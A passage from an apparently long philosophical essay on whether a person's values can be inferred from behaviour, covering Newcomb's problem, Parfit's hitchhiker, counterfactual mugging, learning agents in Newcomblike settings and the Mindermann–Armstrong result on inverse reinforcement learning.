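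Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear a woman talking to her husband on the telephone. She repeats that he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the motions of an enormous number of physical particles. If the Martian didn't know about beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic to it.

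In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett linked this idea to compression. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. The commuter's three utilities meet this standard because they replace an endless list of choices between gambles. The utilities are part of a description of her choices, as behaviourists think, but the description works only because those choices are regular. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right.

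A mentalist will want more than this. If the commuter who weighs the risk of rain and the one who copies her mother always make the same choices, then by Dennett's standard the same pattern is real in both. Omega would have to examine how they reach their decisions to find out which of them is weighing anything.

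## What does taking one box show about a person's utility function?

People may take one box in Newcomb's problem for different reasons, because their choice depends on their decision rule as well as their utility function.

Suppose Edith and Carla each face a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the clear box holds $1,000. Edith cares only about money and reasons evidentially. Carla reasons causally, but she hates looking greedy, so taking only one box is worth $1,500 to her. For simplicity, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to both of them.

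Edith compares $900,000 with $101,000 and takes one box. Carla thinks the million is there with some probability *q*, which her choice can't affect. One box is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,500 to her and both boxes are worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so she takes one box too. Nobody could tell the two women apart from this choice, but other versions of the problem separate them:

| Clear box | Accuracy | Edith | Carla |
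|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | One box | One box |
| $1,000 | 50% | Both boxes | One box |
| $2,000 | 90% | One box | Both boxes |

If the predictor is only guessing, Edith expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both, so she switches to taking both, as she would at any accuracy below 50.05%. Carla doesn't use the accuracy in her calculation, so she still takes one. But if the clear box holds $2,000, Carla takes both, because taking only one is worth $1,500 to her. Edith still takes one if the predictor is 90% accurate, because she expects $900,000 from one box and $102,000 from both.

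Distinguishing Edith from a causal reasoner who values taking one box requires varying both the money and the predictor's accuracy. At 90% accuracy, Edith switches to both boxes once the clear box holds more than $800,000, but so would a causal reasoner who placed a fixed value of $800,000 on taking one box. Each percentage point of accuracy moves Edith's switching point by $20,000, while the causal reasoner's stays at $800,000.

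These tests don't require a perfect predictor. Neal argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that we could set up Newcomb's problem in real life with a predictor just accurate enough for evidential decision theory to recommend one box, though he thinks the rational choice is still to take both. Omega could run the 50% version by tossing a coin instead of predicting, as long as it told the players so.

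### One rule for both

The tests work because Carla's value for taking one box is a fixed sum. If it may depend on what she knows about the predictor, a causal reasoner can imitate Edith perfectly. At accuracy *p*, Edith takes one box whenever the clear box holds less than

1,000,000 × (2*p* − 1) dollars.

A causal reasoner will always choose as Edith does if she values taking one box at exactly $800,000 when the predictor is 90% accurate, $500,000 at 75% and nothing at 50%. An evidential reasoner can imitate Carla in the same way, but at 90% accuracy taking one box would have to be worth −$798,500 to her.

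If utility may depend on the whole history, including everything the person knows about the boxes, it is easier for Omega to use the trivial utility function. For Edith at 90% accuracy, taking one box then has utility 1 whether or not the million is there, so its expected utility is 1 however likely the million is. The evidential and causal calculations therefore give the same answer. Omega can describe both women as causal reasoners, or both as evidential ones, so the fit isn't evidence of which rule either of them uses.

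### Someone who may be in a simulation

Beliefs can also explain the choice. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a causal reasoner who cares only about money but suspects that she may be a simulation, which the predictor is running to find out what the real person will do. Call her Simone. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. If she is the real person, taking one box loses her $1,000. When she thinks the two equally likely, one box is better by

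0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

If she cares about the real person's money as much as her own, she should take one box when she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,001 chance that she is the simulation.

Cooper and colleagues describe a fallible predictor that tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the person and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box, so it is right 75% of the time overall. Someone choosing a policy in advance would expect $750,000 from taking one box and $251,000 from taking both.

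Simone could be the real person after heads, the real person after tails, or the simulation after tails. On one view, these are equally likely, so she should think the chance that she is the simulation is one third. On the other, the chance of tails stays at one half, because she would be facing the boxes however the coin landed. Dividing that half equally between the two tails possibilities makes the chance that she is the simulation one quarter.

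If Simone says one third, she switches to both boxes when the clear box holds more than $500,000, as Edith does at 75% accuracy. They also agree at every higher accuracy if the predictor simulates more often, so neither of our tests can tell them apart. If Simone says one quarter, she switches at about $333,000, so with $400,000 in the clear box she would take both boxes while Edith would still take one.

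We could also tell Simone that the predictor used a questionnaire instead of a simulation. She might then take both boxes. But Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps she should identify with anything certain to match her choice, in which case learning about the questionnaire would make no difference. They also prove that such beliefs can't always make a causal reasoner choose the policy that is best in advance, because they fail in some problems where a tiny change in a person's policy makes the predictor's behaviour change abruptly.

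### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a person needs a rescuer who wants payment afterwards. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (Barta, 2010) describes a version in which Omega finds somebody dying in the desert. Omega will rescue the person only if it predicts that the person will give it one cent after recovering. The two never speak, so the person has not promised to pay.

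Anyone who survives this must be someone who pays. Barta compares two explanations. The survivor may value Omega's gain more than the cent, or may be entirely selfish but have a decision rule that leads people in this position to pay.

Edith's rule doesn't work for the second explanation. Once she is safe in town, she knows that Omega rescued her. Paying can't cause the rescue, and it isn't evidence of anything she would be glad to learn, so she would keep the cent. Omega, predicting this, would leave her in the desert. A selfish causal reasoner would also keep the cent and be left there. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of functional decision theory would pay, because the same decision function determines both Omega's prediction and the choice in town, so if its output is "keep the cent", Omega doesn't rescue them.

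Barta prefers the selfish explanation because it makes fewer assumptions. It doesn't assume that the survivor cares about Omega for its own sake. It does assume that only certain decision rules get people out of the desert, but Barta thinks this doesn't count against it, because that is true on either explanation.

That argument counts the unusual value that one explanation adds to an ordinary decision rule, but leaves out the unusual decision rule that the other adds to an ordinary value. People who would pay survive the desert whatever their reason, so their survival shows only that something makes them pay. Barta has a better case if the same rule can replace many separate values, as he thinks it can. He applies it to parents, with natural selection in the role of Omega. A line of parents who didn't look after their children would have died out, so he suggests that selfish people with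 the right decision rule would care for their children just as loving parents do.

A commenter called Perplexed replied that evolution had probably changed our utility functions rather than our decision rule. In Perplexed's version, the hitchhiker promises to pay, and an ordinary driver judges from his body language that he means it. The hitchhiker later pays because he would hate breaking a promise more than losing the money. Likewise, parents simply care about their children's welfare. On this view, standard decision theory needs no changes, and experiments on people's choices can measure these values.

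Perplexed's explanation doesn't cover Barta's own case, which contains no promise. But it gives us a third kind of hitchhiker, and the three behave differently when we change the rescue:

| Hitchhiker | Omega rescues only people who would pay, with no promise | A driver rescues everybody and hopes for a cent | A driver rescues anyone who promises a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the rescuer's gain | Pays | Pays | Pays |
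| Selfish, with a rule like functional decision theory | Pays | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Selfish, but hates breaking promises | Would keep it, so stays in the desert | Keeps it | Pays |

Barta calls his two explanations observationally equivalent. This is true in the one case he considers, but the explanations imply different behavior when the rescue no longer depends on a prediction.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz makes a point similar to Perplexed's about designing agents. He imagines two identical prisoners. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish causal reasoner confesses, because that shortens her own sentence whatever her twin does. Now suppose she cares as much about her twin's years in prison as her own. If the twin stays silent, staying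 silent too makes their combined sentence two years instead of ten. If the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is therefore never worse than confessing and sometimes much better, even though her decision rule hasn't changed.

Schwarz says that if he were building an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it a causal reasoner that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation hardly ever arises. If he is right, most of what we see people do for one another fits either explanation.

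### Paying after a lost toss

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega tells someone that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. She knows that Omega is honest and that they will never meet again. She hadn't heard of the deal before the toss, so she had no chance to commit to paying in advance.

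Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950

on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, however, paying means losing $100 and refusing means losing nothing. Causal and evidential reasoners agree about this, because neither expects the payment to bring in any money or to be a sign of money already on its way. If someone judges her options by what she now knows, and still pays, then paying must itself be worth more than $100 to her. The only other possibility is that she doesn't judge them this way, and instead follows whichever policy was best before the toss.

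We can tell these two people apart much as we did Edith and Carla. Suppose one values paying at $150 and the other cares only about money but follows the best policy. If the reward for heads falls to $50, a policy of paying loses $25 on average, so only the woman who values paying will pay the $100. If the reward stays at $10,000 and Omega asks for $200, only the woman who follows the best policy will pay.

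A commenter on Nesov's post gave an everyday version of the problem. Two tickets remain in a draw for $10,000, and one of them will win. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one for you for $100. He picks the losing ticket and asks you to pay him back. Another commenter agreed that you owe Bob the $100, but a third pointed out that paying him is also an investment in a friendship. Most people's values would lead them to pay Bob anyway, so we can learn little from this example about whether they follow policies.

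Omega's deal also complicates fitting a utility function to a person's whole policy. The commuter's policy had no effect on the weather, so her best policy took the best action at every history she could reach. In Omega's deal, the reward after heads depends on what the person would do after tails. If utility is money, the best policy includes paying, even though paying is the worse action at the only history where the person has to choose. So if she pays, a utility function equal to money fits her policy as a whole but not the one choice she makes, while the trivial function fits both.

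### Is the predictor fair?

Edith and Carla both take one box, so a predictor that responds only to their choices will treat them alike. A predictor could instead reserve the $1,000,000 for people who value only money. Edith would then leave with $1,000,000 and Carla with nothing, although both took one box.

*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) studies predictors that observe how a person reasons. Players who take their own predictability into account choose one box, while those who ignore it choose both, and evolution favours the players who take one box. In this model, a predictor that knows how a player reasons can work out what the player will choose. But Carla ignores her predictability and still takes one box, so a predictor that saw only her reasoning would expect her to take both and would leave the box empty.

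Yudkowsky and Soares would call such a predictor unfair. They imagine a rule of choosing whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It is a terrible rule, but its followers would do very well if a predictor rewarded people for using it. They informally define a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to whether someone will take one box, whatever their reasons. They know of no fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than its rivals.

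They admit that fairness is hard to define exactly. Suppose somebody makes a copy of an agent called Fiona and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. Fiona always loses, while other people may win. The punishment depends only on what each player does, but the game seems unfair to her. For a proper comparison, every other player should face a copy of themselves, but there is no general method for translating problems this way.

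Schwarz doubts that there is a neutral definition of a fair problem. A defender of causal decision theory can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the outcome depends on what is in the second box, which the chooser can't control. We can count the problem as fair only if we let the outcome depend on the choice through the prediction, which is what the two sides disagree about.

A related dispute is whether it makes sense to act on a disposition just because it was worth having. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (Chappell, 2010) gives the example of a demon that scans people's brains and tortures everyone who is rational enough. Being irrational would be useful, but that wouldn't make irrational actions sensible. Commenters replied that such cases are irrelevant because the demon responds to how people think, not to what they would do.

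Chappell's other example, adapted from Parfit, is harder to dismiss. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever the cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and makes it obvious that he will. Tom leaves him alone until a mental glitch makes him threaten Joe again. Joe ignores him and they both die. Chappell concludes that the disposition to ignore threats was a good one to acquire but that Joe was foolish to act on it.

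Joe took the pill because he wanted to stay alive, but anyone who saw only the explosion might infer that he cared more about defying Tom than about staying alive. To learn his motive from his behaviour, we would also have to see him take the pill and know what he expected it to do.

The best disposition also depends on which predictors a person is likely to meet. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose a person will meet No-mega with probability *n* and otherwise Omega. Being disposed to pay Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *n*) on average, and being disposed to refuse is worth $10,000 × *n*. Paying is the better policy only if *n* is below about 33%. So two people who care equally about money and both follow the best policy may still treat Omega differently because they expect to meet different predictors.

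### Agents that learn from their payoffs

Edith and Carla apply a decision rule to a problem they understand. A machine may instead learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) asked what happens to such an agent when its rewards depend on its policy as well as its actions. In one of their examples, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know that it is always cautious.

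The agents in the study keep an estimate of how much each action pays. They mostly choose the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes try others. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probability *x* of taking one box, and puts 10 in the second box with that probability. The clear box holds 5. The average payoffs are:

- one box: 10*x*
- both boxes: 10*x* + 5
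- the policy as a whole: *x* × 10*x* + (1 − *x*) × (10*x* + 5) = 5 + 5*x*

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But whatever its current policy, the agent sees in its records that taking both boxes earns 5 more. So it takes both boxes more and more often, the predictor fills the second box less and less often, and the agent ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if certain learning agents settle on a policy, it must be a *ratifiable* one, meaning that every action the policy might take is a best action given that the agent has that policy. The result applies to agents that never stop trying every action, whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles down, and that increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

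The result is weaker if the agent stops experimenting. The actions it still takes must then give equal rewards, but untried actions may give more. An agent that always takes one box meets this condition because it takes only one action. It could keep taking one box and earning 10 without ever finding out that taking both would have earned 15.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, a person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the person will be. In the paper's version, Death knows only the probability of each choice, so the best policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the only ratifiable policy. But one common kind of learner nearly always takes the action that currently looks best, so it can't settle on an even split. Another kind switches more gradually between actions with similar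 estimated values. In simulations of a variant where the best policy is to flee two thirds of the time, this second kind reliably learned that policy if it reduced its experimenting slowly enough.

Even agents that learn gradually may never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose them equally often. Whenever an agent gets close to an even mixture, its estimates push it away again, and the researchers proved that its policy almost certainly never settles. They suspect, but have not proved, the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does, and a loss is ten times as bad as a win is good. In simulations of this game, the agents kept changing which move they favoured.

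A learner's choice in Newcomb's problem also depends on what the predictor can foresee. In the more usual version, the predictor forecasts the act with a fixed accuracy, even when the learner is only experimenting. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem. With the original sums and 90% accuracy, the learner would find that one box pays more on average, so it would learn to take one. The same learner, wanting the same money, therefore behaves like an evidential reasoner when the predictor can foresee its experiments and like a causal reasoner when the predictor knows only its probabilities.

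An agent can avoid the losing policy by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that does this. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The clear box held 1, and the second box held 10 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below. Someone who assumed that the agent reasoned causally would have to conclude that, above 55%, it valued the act of taking one box at more than 1, even though its only rewards were the amounts in the boxes.

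## Can the predictor read a person's values off their behaviour?

Omega can't read a person's values off their behaviour alone. It also has to assume something about how well people pursue what they want, and it can't check that assumption by watching them for longer.

Suppose that when Sam is relaxed, he turns down cigarettes and says he wants to stop smoking, but when he is stressed, he smokes. Omega knows his whole policy, including everything he would say if asked. Most people would conclude that Sam wants to stop and is bad at it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how heavily that conclusion depends on assumptions beyond his behaviour.

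### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as two parts. The *reward function* R serves as a utility function, giving a number to each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns those numbers into behaviour, including every bias and lapse, so the person's policy is π = p(R). A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with Sam if together they produce exactly his policy.

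One compatible pair matches the ordinary view of him. A cigarette gives Sam 3 points of pleasure now and costs him 5 points of health later, while refusing scores 0. When he is relaxed he counts both, gets −2 and refuses. When he is stressed he counts only the pleasure, gets 3 and smokes. But other pairs produce the same behaviour:

| Reading | What Sam wants | How he chooses | What a friend should do |
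|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pleasure, but health more | Ignores his health when stressed | Keep cigarettes away from him |
| Perfect planner | To do exactly what he does | Picks the best action | Leave him alone |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Follows his policy whatever the rewards | Anything, since nothing matters to him |
| Self-defeating planner | To do anything except what he does | Picks the worst action | Stop him, whatever he is doing |
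| Ordinary, reversed | To be ill, though he dislikes smoking | Ignores his health when stressed, and picks the worst action | Make him smoke |

The perfect planner's reward is the trivial utility function. The self-defeating planner's reward is the negative of that function, and picking the lowest negated score is the same as picking the highest original score. Reversing the ordinary reading works the same way. Smoking then scores 2 when Sam is relaxed and −3 when he is stressed, refusing still scores 0, and he always picks the option with the lower score.

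The *no-free-lunch theorem* is more general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. To prove this for Sam, take the planner that outputs his policy whatever reward function it receives. His behaviour is therefore consistent with wanting only to collect teapots and being very bad at it.

This matters to anyone who wants to help Sam. Suppose a friend must either take the cigarettes away or leave them. The right choice is worth 1 to Sam and the wrong one −1, so either choice could turn out 2 points worse than the other. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no method guarantees a smaller one. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues of the general result that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the worst possible one.

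### Do simpler explanations win?

The strange readings are very simple by Mindermann and Armstrong's measure, even though they look contrived. The measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. So preferring the simplest explanation may not let Omega rule the strange readings out.

Suppose the shortest program for any pair compatible with Sam is 10,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for his policy. Another instruction turns that policy into the trivial function, and a planner that picks the highest number takes only a few lines. If these additions take 100 bits in total, the perfect-planner reading is at most 10,100 bits long. The indifferent and self-defeating planners are just as easy to build from the policy, so all three readings are close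 to the minimum. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so the ordinary reading and its reverse are about equally long.

The argument works only in a programming language where these extra steps are short. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the ordinary reading, which would then have the shortest program. Switching from one language to another changes the length of any program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the two languages and can be as large as we like, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

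Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that if the planner has access to the reward function's code, it can detect the trivial function, run Sam's policy once and return the action it outputs. Without that shortcut, the trivial function would be slow, because the planner would have to run the policy again for every action it considers.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but don't prove, that the ordinary reading is longer than the strange ones. They argue that a sensible account of a person must say how strong each bias is, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even so, if Sam's brain contains something like a set of wants and a flawed planner,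 describing them might be the shortest way to describe what he does.

In that case simplicity could favour the ordinary reading after all. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so a reading that is 10 bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. But it would be rash to rely on this advantage, because describing the readings in a different language could easily reverse it, and a brain may not divide neatly into wants and a planner.

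Physics also allows contrived theories, such as general relativity with two cancelling minus signs added. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. The readings of Sam's behaviour also make the same predictions, but the choice between them does make a practical difference, because his friend should hide the cigarettes under one reading and hand them over under another.

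### The milder ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described an ambiguity problem with this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Even if we assume that the agent behaves optimally, many reward functions fit its behaviour, including one that gives 0 to everything. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

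Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. A less obvious example is giving the commuter 5 extra points when she sets out for the office each morning and taking 5 away when she sets out for home. If later points aren't discounted, the two changes cancel out every day however she travels, so her best policy stays the same.

A change of circumstances can reveal the difference. If a flood turns back everyone who sets out for the office, a commuter with the extra reward would keep setting out and collecting 5 points each time, while the ordinary commuter would stay at home. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different weights on the future, can resolve such cases. The result assumes that choices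 are slightly random in a particular way.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions can't be told apart using various kinds of data, even with unlimited amounts of it. They also examined how the importance of this ambiguity depends on what the reward function is used for. Doubling all of one person's rewards, for example, doesn't change which policy is best for that person, but it does change the total when several people's rewards are added up.

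Economists have the same problem with people's beliefs and patience. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor without further restrictions. Part of the reason is that there are more unknowns than observations. If we know the probability that the commuter walks under each of two skies, we have two numbers, but there are four rewards to find, one for walking and one for the bus under each sky. Fixing the bus rewards leaves only the two for walking, but we still have to assume we know how she weighs the future and what she expects to happen.

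All these methods also assume a planner. Without that assumption, the flood doesn't help Omega infer the commuter's values, because the indifferent planner outputs whatever she does in a flood, which Omega already knew.

### When is Sam right about himself?

Sam says he wants to stop, but Omega could treat this statement as one more action, just as it could with Maurice's answers. The statement is evidence of what Sam wants only if we assume that he is sometimes right about what he wants.

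Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, *normative*. A predictor can't learn these assumptions from observation alone. They think people must share many of them, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

The hard part is deciding when to believe someone. People answer survey questions differently when the order changes, and they have trouble seeing their own biases. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices and then argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. Suppose Sam says, when he is stressed, that life is short and he would rather enjoy it. If we believe people only when they are relaxed, we get the ordinary reading, but we probably chose that rule because we already accepted the reading.

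A few uncontroversial assumptions might be enough to rule out the reversed readings. Armstrong discussed this with commenters on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. One had picked up a knife in the kitchen that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this ruled them out. It does so only if we assume he didn't want to be stabbed, since a self-defeating planner who wanted to be stabbed would also have made the sandwich.

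Armstrong agreed that any particular reading is easy to reject, but said that a great many others remain. For example, if we ruled out reading Sam as a perfect, indifferent or self-defeating planner, we could still read Sam as a perfect planner when relaxed and an indifferent one when stressed. Armstrong thought that adding enough examples to exclude every unreasonable reading would amount to writing the answer by hand.

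Another commenter proposed requiring a simple reward function and a planner that is good at achieving it, then noticed that this tends to pick out simple goals such as increasing entropy. The commenter who gave the knife example was right that the theorem only rules out inferring values without any assumptions. A few assumptions might be enough, but nobody in the discussion produced a set that would work.

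### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

The most common assumption in practice is *noisy rationality*, the idea that people usually choose what is better for them but make random mistakes. This works badly for Sam, whose mistakes aren't random. Suppose someone who wants to stop smoking accepts 10% of the cigarettes they're offered, and someone who wants to smoke accepts 90%. If Sam smokes on ten stressed evenings in a row, the predictor would multiply the odds that he wants to smoke by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

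*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) uses a more realistic planner. It assumes that a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. It cites experiments in which limited foresight explained people's choices better than full foresight did. This assumption closely matches the ordinary reading of Sam. But if the reward may depend on the situation, and stress is part of the situation, a cigarette could be worth 6 points to him when he is stressed. He could then fully foresee the 5 points of harm and still smoke, for a net gain of 1.

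*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes instead that we learn how people make mistakes by giving them tasks where we already know the reward. For example, we might pay Sam to solve puzzles under stress, find that he ignores later penalties, and conclude that he also ignores the later harm from cigarettes. This assumes that he wanted the money and that he makes the same kind of mistake in both settings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an earlier attempt to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties.

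*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model on simulated agents whose desires, beliefs and goals the researchers know. The model then infers these from the agents' routes, assuming that each agent takes a nearly shortest path to its goal. This assumption is reasonable for someone walking to a café. According to the paper, if an agent's route were strongly irrational, its behaviour would no longer show what it intends.

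People may also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the learner's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. Watching such a learner can reveal the best option but not how good the others are. For example, it can show that the viewer likes thrillers best, but not whether they like comedies almost as much or hate them.

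We can learn more if the person ends up choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward), where β measures how reliably they choose what is better. If Sam smokes on three evenings out of four, the difference in reward between smoking and not smoking is

ln 3 / β,

which is 1.10 if β is 1 and 0.55 if β is 2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that β isn't negative. If it were −1, the difference would be −1.10, so Sam would dislike smoking and tend to choose what he dislikes. The self-defeating reading has come back as a minus sign on one parameter.

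### Can an experiment separate bias from preference?

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer who sees people's choices but not their outcomes. Suppose one restaurant serves a good meal on 80% of visits and another on 40%, and a diner fails to notice half of the good meals. The rates will seem to this diner to be 40% and 20%. An unbiased diner in a town where those are the true rates will behave identically if both diners start with the same expectations and learn by the same rule. The observer can therefore only guess which diner is biased.

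An experiment can sometimes help the observer detect a bias. If a diner has *confirmation bias* and tends to disregard bad meals at a favourite restaurant, the observer can arrange a series of bad meals there. An unbiased diner will eventually stop going, while the biased one will keep going back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough series distinguishes the two as reliably as the observer likes, provided both diners start out confident enough in the restaurant. The same test fails for the diner who overlooks half of the good meals, because that diner and an unbiased one both see only bad meals during the test.

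Omega would learn nothing new from these experiments, because a whole policy already includes what the diner would do after any series of bad meals. The experiments also work only because Biechy and colleagues assume that both diners want good meals. Someone who keeps returning to a terrible restaurant could be biased or could like terrible food.

### Looking inside the person

Omega could examine how Sam makes his decisions as well as what he decides. Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards give her a full house of three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is 1 of the 990 hands he could have. But he has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls.

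Alice may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she almost certainly will. Or she may want to lose, to flatter Bob because she is attracted to him, and think from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both explanations. If we could read the procedure she follows, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are high, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are low.

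This works only if we know what the parts of the procedure mean. A line of code labelled "probability of winning" might calculate something else, and the parts of a brain have no labels. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make this objection to attempts to find goals inside AI systems. Such attempts depend on interpreting the system's internal states, just as behavioural methods depend on assumptions about what a goal is.

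Knowing exactly how something works isn't always enough to tell what it wants. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until somebody flips its switch, and then presses another. It might want to press the first button, so that flipping the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press the second, so that the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch might change what it enjoys. All three descriptions fit, even though we know everything about how the machine works. One commenter suggested checking whether the switch damages the machine's evolutionary fitness, but that assumes fitness has something to do with what it wants.

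People have much more inside them than this machine. If we found the part of Sam's brain that estimates the harm from smoking, we could see whether he stops using the estimate under stress or uses it as usual and gives in to a stronger craving. That would help us tell whether he has short foresight or values a cigarette at 6 points, which we can't tell from his behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI systems. It looks for internal representations relevant to a goal and judges behaviour against what the system represents, so that a mistaken belief doesn't look like a different goal.

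A reader called Veedrac objected that people's preferences are plain facts, and that anyone who denied that Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony would be wrong. Armstrong replied, in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, that having preferences is an interpretation we apply to a person, and that it feels like a fact because evolution gave us all similar ways of interpreting each other. Armstrong argued that an AI without these could predict us perfectly and conclude that we are fully rational, and that it would not be wrong.

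Veedrac has the stronger argument about feelings, because a person in agony feels it however anyone interprets it. A framework containing only a policy, a planner and a reward function leaves that out. But feelings don't settle every question about what a person wants. Sam may truly crave the cigarette and dread the illness, and we would still have to decide whether a friend should act on the craving or the dread.

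### Which goals would produce someone like Sam?

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from the physical object instead of its behaviour. He imagines a world made of cells that change by fixed rules, in which a person is just a pattern of cells. To find out what the pattern wants, he asks how likely it is that someone who wanted to maximise a utility function *u* would have chosen that pattern. Bayes' theorem then gives

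P(*u* given the pattern) = P(the pattern given *u*) × P(*u*) / P(the pattern).

P(*u*) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(the pattern given *u*) is higher for patterns that are good at maximising *u*, and lower if many other patterns would do equally well. For instance, most things increase entropy, so Sam's doing so is little evidence that he wants to.

This rules out the reversed reading, because a designer who wanted Sam to be ill would be unlikely to produce someone who turns down cigarettes whenever he is relaxed. But it works because Oesterheld assumes the designer is approximately rational, which is the kind of assumption Mindermann and Armstrong say we need. He accepts that the probabilities are ultimately subjective, and that the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory makes it hard to say what a rational choice of pattern would be.

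The trivial function is harder to exclude, because a designer who wanted exactly Sam's behaviour would almost certainly produce something like Sam. Oesterheld relies on the prior, P(*u*), to penalise functions tailored to one person's behaviour. Suppose the trivial function takes 10,000 bits to write down, while "pleasure, but health more" takes 200. The prior then favours the ordinary reading by a factor of 2⁹⁸⁰⁰. But if a designer who wanted pleasure and health was equally likely to produce any of 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ different people, the chance of getting Sam is 1 in 2⁹⁸⁰⁰, and the two readings tie.

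Oesterheld defines a person's welfare as the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. This is sensible if the probabilities are good. But if a reward function and its reverse were equally likely, they would cancel out and Sam's welfare would always be zero.

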